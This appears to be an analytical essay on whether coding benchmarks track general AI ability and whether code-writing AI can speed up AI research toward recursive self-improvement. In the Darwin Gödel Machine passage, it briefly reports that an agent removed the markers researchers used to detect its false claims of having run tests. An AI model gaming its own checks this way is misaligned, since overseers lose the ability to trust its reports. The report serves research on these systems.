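In February 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated that the 80% horizon for its cyber tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and newer models have since exceeded that trend. Cybersecurity involves so much code, however, that this trend is weak evidence of progress in skills unrelated to programming. METR notes that the key skills of management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in America, are mostly missing from the benchmarks it compared.

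### Do benchmark scores move together?

AI models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* compared 15 benchmarks using rank correlation, which is 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. A model's rank at coding is therefore a decent guide to its rank in other categories.

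Coding skill may correlate with other skills only because newer models tend to be better at both, so the correlation doesn't show that coding skill causes the others, or even that they have much in common. A company could have one team that works only on coding and another that works only on legal drafting. If each yearly model is better at both, the rank correlation between the two skills will be 1, even though disbanding the coding team wouldn't affect legal drafting. Epoch warns that benchmarks covering a long span of release dates will show higher correlations for this reason.

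Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds that would produce nearly the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" one, developers have to work on each ability separately, and scores rise together because customers want all of the abilities.

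Epoch looked for differences using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that capture as much of the variation between models as possible. The first combination gave positive weight to every benchmark and captured about half the variation. The second gave positive weight to agentic tasks and negative weight to vision and advanced mathematics, a pattern that a colleague recognised as typical of Anthropic's Claude models. The pattern was only borderline significant, but it is what we would expect if Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and the effort hadn't carried over to mathematics.

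Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found the same imbalance by another method, though by then the gap in mathematics seemed to be closing. The mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their general scores on Epoch's index, while earlier models had larger gaps. Outsiders can't tell whether the gap narrowed because Anthropic trained its models more on mathematics, which would support the contingent view, or because better coding also improved their mathematics, which would support the deep view.

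The common factor may also have become weaker. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) analysed four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding. One factor explained 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among four models released after September 2024, when developers began to build models that reason at length. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are far too few to confirm a change. He also found almost no correlation (0.04) between scores on a test of short Python programs and a hard test of general knowledge. This may be because the best models scored near the top of the Python test, so the differences between their scores were mostly noise.

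Even a strong common factor would only describe how the scores vary. Psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether the equivalent factor in people is a real mental capacity or a summary of many overlapping ones. Comparisons among models can also miss a weakness they all share. If no model retained what it learned about its job from one day to the next, their rankings at coding and at everything else could still agree perfectly. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a forum post, points out that some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models, which a single scale of difficulty can't represent.

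Epoch suggests testing models on something unusual that they couldn't have practised, to see whether the general factor predicts the results. But developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders don't know what counts as unusual. Experiments that vary the amount of code in training provide more direct evidence of causation, and they have found mostly modest benefits.

### Why programming might be ahead of other skills

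In their report on the 2025 contest, Chollet and colleagues name two conditions for reliably automating a field without new science: the training data covers the field well, and the results can be checked automatically. Programming meets both unusually well because there is a vast amount of public code and programs can be checked with tests.

Many other tasks meet only one condition. There are plenty of condolence letters online, but no automatic way to check whether a new one would comfort anybody. An insurer could compare a machine's payouts with the correct amounts, but its claims procedure may not appear in any public text. The insurer could fix this by writing the procedure down and giving it to a developer, so whether a field meets the conditions can change. Meeting them costs money, though, and Chollet and colleagues think automation currently depends on how much society is willing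 to pay for expertise, data and computing.

They claim that the two conditions together are enough, which leaves open whether both are necessary. Models became good translators even though no program can check exactly whether a translation is good. So a field without an automatic check isn't necessarily safe from automation. Automating it may just take longer or require human judges.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a more practical explanation in an October 2025 interview with Patel. Code is text, which language models handle well, and programmers already have tools that an agent can use, such as those that show what it changed. Slides are harder because their layout is visual and they lack equivalent tools. The fact that code is text can't be the whole explanation, because poems are text too.

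At the time, Karpathy made fairly limited use of models for code. *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits* quotes him describing a project of just over a month in which he still wrote much of the code from scratch and let a model complete lines as he typed. Agents have improved so much since then that his habits are poor evidence about today's systems, but his reasons for treating code as a special case have held up better. In an April 2026 passage that Willison quotes, he added that some abilities are worth more to business customers, so the largest part of a company's team works on improving them.

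These advantages make programming a biased sample of what a model can do. Similarly, if a student has a private tutor only for mathematics, judging her French by her mathematics mark will probably overestimate it.

### When the coding scores themselves are wrong

Even a model's skill at programming is hard to judge from its test scores. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of the best-known test of whether models can repair real software. Engineers examined 138 of its 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in about 82 of them (59.4%).

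Most of the faults make scores too low. In one problem, the tests require a function called "get_annotation", but that name isn't in the instructions, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails. In another, the instructions describe one bug, but the tests check for fixes to three. A model that solved every sound problem but failed all 82 faulty ones would have scored 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so the slow progress near the end may have been due more to the test than to the models.

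Other evidence suggests that scores were too high. The problems come from public projects, so models can be trained on the answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible to solve from the instructions. In one case, its reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the instructions didn't, and correctly noted that it appeared in a later version of the software. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce details of one problem and its solution from the problem's identification number alone.

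OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation later that year. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are also broken. Some tests are too strict, and others are so weak that an incomplete solution can pass. Over eight months, the best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It might have made sensible guesses about what the tests required, remembered answers or passed weak tests with incomplete solutions, and the score doesn't show which.

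Code can also pass sound tests without being good enough to use. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written changes without being told who wrote them. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for how often they rejected human changes that the projects had accepted. Some of the rejected code was badly written, and some broke other parts of the program or didn't fix the problem. The newest model in the study dates from late 2025, and the models had no chance to respond to criticism as a human programmer would. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a basic limit on what the models can do.

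Epoch used SWE-bench Verified as one of the benchmarks for its general factor, so the benchmark's faults could also affect the correlations. Arbitrary failures would tend to hide a real connection between coding and other skills. Leaked answers could create a false connection, because newer and larger models have probably memorized more of them and also do better on everything else.

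## Can systems that write code bring about AGI by doing AI research?

Systems that write code could help bring about AGI by speeding up AI research, even if they were poor at everything else. AI already writes most of the code at Anthropic. But writing code is only part of AI research, and the best current estimate is that better models don't speed up research enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people and computers.

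An AI might take over AI research in stages. It would first write the code that researchers ask for, then run whole experiments, including handling failures and interpreting the results, and finally choose which questions to investigate. If each gain makes models better at research, the next gain should come sooner.

Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, but disagree about when it begins. Two researchers at METR (2026) found that some people use the term for any feedback in which a model's abilities help make better models. Others require feedback strong enough to keep growth accelerating, or an AI that develops its successor with no human help. Some feedback clearly already exists, but no company claims to have an AI that can develop its successor alone.

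### From Good's argument to agents that edit themselves

The mathematician I. J. Good made the classic argument in 1965. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

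The current proposal starts with a narrower system than Good's argument, which starts with something beyond AGI. It is therefore unclear whether the improvements would lead to general intelligence or only to better coding.

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber described a self-improving program called the Gödel machine. It can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that looks for rewrites, but only after proving that the change will bring more reward than continuing to search. It remains theoretical because such proofs are extremely hard to find. For example, an engineer who thinks a different training schedule would improve a neural network usually can't prove it and has to test the schedule.

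The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues introduced in 2025, replaces proof with testing. It starts with a collection containing one coding agent. It then repeatedly picks an agent from the collection, has it edit its own code, and tests the new version on programming problems. Working versions join the collection even if they aren't the best so far, because a mediocre agent may have a very good descendant. The score on a sample of SWE-bench problems rose from 20% to 50%.

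The agents improved their harness, for example by adding better file-editing tools and by comparing several solutions before choosing one. The underlying language model never changed, so the system got better at using that model but didn't produce a better one. Testing also gave a weaker guarantee than proof. When the researchers tried to stop agents from falsely claiming to have run tests, one agent removed the markers used to detect those claims.

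Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, also from 2025, did improve the training of the models that it uses. It evolves programs much as Pang's system for ARC-AGI did, with Gemini models proposing the changes. AlphaEvolve made one of the basic routines in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the routine took up only about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovers about 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. These savings are valuable at Google's scale, but they are small steps toward an intelligence explosion.

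### Why faster coding may do little

The same limit applies to research as a whole. If coding takes up a share *p* of the work and becomes *s* times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

The time spent on other work limits how much research speeds up when only coding gets faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Suppose coding takes 40% of research time and becomes 10 times faster. Coding then takes 4% of the original total and the other work still takes 60%, so research becomes about 1.56 times faster (1/0.64). If coding took no time, research would be only about 1.67 times faster.

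Suppose the other 60% consists of 40% waiting for experiments to run and 20% deciding what to do. With coding already 10 times faster, making decisions 10 times faster too would raise the overall speed-up to about 2.2. Running experiments twice as fast instead would raise it to about 2.3, so more chips could help as much as far faster decisions. Experiments need a lot of computing. On one estimate, they took 90% of the computing that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and the final training of models took only 10%.

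The calculation assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work, which may understate the benefit of automated coding. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that greatly reduced one kind of error. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years, so presumably nobody would have done the work without Claude. An AI that chose better experiments could also save far more than the time spent choosing, because researchers would waste fewer runs. But more code also creates more work, and Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck.

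*Recursive Superintelligence*, by GV, an investor in the start-up Recursive, summarises the start-up's thesis as "AI is code, and now AI can code." The claim that AI is code is only partly true, because a trained model's abilities are in its weights, which depend on data and computing power as well as code. Someone with all of OpenAI's code but only a laptop could not train GPT-6 Astra.

### When would progress sustain itself?

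*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines when AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and chips stayed fixed. It starts with algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when researchers find a way to train an equally capable model with half the computing power.

Suppose efficiency stands at 100 and rises by 50 in a year, which is 50% growth. Once it reaches 200, it must rise by more than 100 a year for growth to be speeding up. In general, a 1% increase in efficiency has to increase the yearly gain by more than 1%. Cunningham and colleagues write this condition as

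*a* + *b* × *c* > 1

Each letter is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows a 1% change in another. Here *a* is the direct effect of past discoveries on the yearly gain, which is low if ideas are getting harder to find, *b* is the effect of more capable models on the yearly gain, and *c* is the effect of efficiency on the models' capabilities. If *a* is 0.4 and *b* × *c* is 0.3, the total is 0.7 and growth gradually slows. If *b* × *c* rises to 0.8, the total is 1.2 and growth accelerates. Good overlooked the case in which the total stays below 1, where machines could design better machines forever but each improvement of the same percentage would take longer than the last.

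To apply the condition, Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and total research effort have both been tripling every year. This implies that each doubling of efficiency makes further progress hard enough that research effort must also double to maintain the pace. They measure capabilities with Epoch AI's index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, and estimate that doubling efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. Progress therefore sustains itself only if a 4.5-point gain at least doubles research effort, which means each point must raise effort by about 15%, compounded continuously.

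A gain of 4.5 points seems to less than double research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI did not clearly make engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that AI makes them four times as productive. If they are right, each point has raised productivity by about 9%, so 4.5 points would raise research effort by about 48%.

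This conclusion depends heavily on uncertain estimates. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year. If that is right and research effort still only triples, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, and 9% is enough. They also think the benefit per point is rising. But the fourfold benefit is probably exaggerated, and research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold because companies are running so many agents. In its note on the paper, METR calls the calibration "very loose" and doesn't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

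Even if progress passed the threshold, it might stay above it only briefly. Suppose training has two stages that each use half the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that stage's computing to zero would double efficiency, and then the gains would stop. Some methods also have a limit, since a program that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that helps to pick only the low-hanging apples.

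Better models also bring in revenue, which pays for more chips, which can train better models. This economic feedback loop could keep progress accelerating even when the condition for algorithms alone isn't met, but it would probably work more slowly because it requires building chip factories and power stations.

### What the companies report

In May 2026, Claude wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

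The fourfold estimate comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, who compared their output with what they would have produced without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and judged that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because people find it hard to estimate how much AI speeds them up.

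Anthropic's performance tests are more objective, but they cover narrower tasks. In one, a model has to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the original code is, so the 52-fold result does not mean that a frontier model could be trained 52 times faster.

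Claude has also run a research project on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Claude's agents closed 97% of it, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

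To test research judgement, Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. A judge, also a Claude model, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had made a good choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions about 20% of the time. If both rates held generally, researchers would have to take a wrong turn at more than about two-thirds of decision points for the judge to prefer Claude's suggestions more than half the time. Claude could still be useful as a second opinion if somebody could tell when its advice was better.

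Anthropic's newest measure, the R&D Automation Index, uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from level 0 (no AI) to level 5 (AI working entirely alone). At level 3 the AI does large parts of the work under close direction, and at level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from general instructions while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none of the areas measured had reached level 5.

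IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude then investigated how the company carried them out, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels, so Claude was grading its own contribution.

The number of tasks above a threshold can also rise suddenly. If "leading" meant doing at least 70% of a task and Claude's usual share rose from 65% to 75%, many tasks would cross the threshold at once, even though the work left for people would shrink by less than a third.

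In September, Anthropic also reported that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration in AI progress. This is compatible with the large increase in code, because if coding takes 40% of research time and the rest gets no faster, even instant coding would make research less than twice as fast.

The same month, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct it, and according to Help Net Security, they had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks it completed successfully. OpenAI also published a chart of what its researchers spend on coding agents. As Willison describes it, the median researcher's daily spending rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August, climbing steeply after late July, when he guesses staff got access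 to Astra. The spending suggests that researchers find the agents useful, but it doesn't measure research output.

### From code to finished work

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. They may have been harsh judges, having already written their own papers on the questions. An additional run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had much the same outcome. Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, but in these the agents' weakness was in the research rather than the code.

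A similar gap appears in the software industry. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. Amdahl's law gives about the same increase in releases if coding is 36% of the work of releasing software and becomes 2.8 times faster. The match may be a coincidence, since more activity isn't the same as faster work, but testing, design and finding users could plausibly take up the other 64%.

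In October 2026, Recursive released Flint, a coding model small enough to run on a laptop. Recursive's *Introducing Flint* says that a "small team of people and agents" built it from scratch in under four months, and that the company's automated research system, the Eureka Machine, helped with nearly every part. Infobae describes some of this work. The system tried different configurations of the network before settling on one with 40 billion weights, of which 2.5 billion are active at a time. It compressed the output layer, which developers usually leave uncompressed, then trained the compressed model to imitate a more precise version of itself. It also wrote optimised code for Apple and NVIDIA chips.

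Flint is good evidence that an AI system can contribute to many stages of building a model. But there is no comparison with a similar team working without the Eureka Machine, so we don't know how much time it saved. Recursive also measured Flint's benchmark scores itself. Flint is a product of the Eureka Machine, not a new version of it. To demonstrate self-improvement, Recursive would have to show that the models its system builds make the system better at research.

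### Is the explosion starting?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Amodei's essay called for regulation and a broader slowdown. A paper that month by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark and others reported that, on some tentative extrapolations, AI could by mid-2028 automate research projects that take months.

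The writer Ramez Naam replied to such claims in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, also from September. He reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, whereas an explosion should show up as accelerating progress. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thinks that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much. He notes that Epoch AI dates the current, faster trend in benchmark scores to early 2024. That was about a year before Claude Code, so coding agents can't have started it.

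Amodei and Naam could both be right about the present, since AI can do a growing share of the research without speeding it up much overall. They disagree more about the future. Naam's evidence might also be slow to change, because a discovery that agents made in August may not reach a released model for months. But if agents keep taking over more of the work and progress still hasn't sped up by late 2027, this delay will be a weak explanation.

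Forecasts varied widely even before these arguments. In a 2025 pilot study by METR, experts put the chance that growth in effective computing power would triple by 2029 at 20%, and superforecasters put it at 8%. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. These are different events, since an AI could build its successor without growth tripling if the work took just as long as before.

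CSET's *When AI Builds AI* concludes that the evidence isn't good enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, and that nearly all of it depends on what companies choose to release. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving and how they divide their spending between staff, experiments and running agents. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, also propose tracking the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than labour. That share should rise if agents are replacing researchers.

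### Would an AI researcher be an AGI?

An AI that could do all of an AI company's research might still fail to learn a job in insurance. Hendrycks and colleagues keep "Recursive AI" separate from AGI for this sort of reason. AI research is also a tiny part of the economically valuable work that OpenAI's charter uses to define AGI.

Cunningham and colleagues make the same distinction in their mathematics, separating the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that are useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones appear in their condition for algorithmic progress to keep accelerating. A company could therefore use AI to cut training costs at an accelerating pace while its models hardly got better at running an office. They consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one, because programming and mathematics are much easier to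 check.

Narrow progress could still lead to a broad system. In one of their examples, an AI trying to raise benchmark scores discovers how a model can learn from very little data and update its own weights while in use. Such a model might remember the claims procedure from one day to the next, and the discovery would count as a step toward AGI even if the AI that made it could only do research.

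Memory may be one of the easier gaps to close in this way, because researchers can test it automatically. They can teach a model a made-up procedure, give it a lot of other work and then see whether it still follows the procedure. Physical skills are harder to test because running more copies of a model doesn't speed up physical processes, such as boiling a kettle. Simulations help only to the extent that they resemble real conditions. Anthropic expects robotics to follow quickly once AI research is fully automated, and expects the skills involved to transfer to the rest of science. So far there is little evidence for either prediction.

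An automated laboratory might also make AGI hard to recognise. Suppose it could collect data for any job a customer described and train a model to do that job as well as a person. Each model would be narrow, but the laboratory as a whole could learn any job. Goldfeder and colleagues, who care about how well a system adapts, might accept the laboratory as what they are looking for. ARC Prize would want to know how much practice each job had taken.
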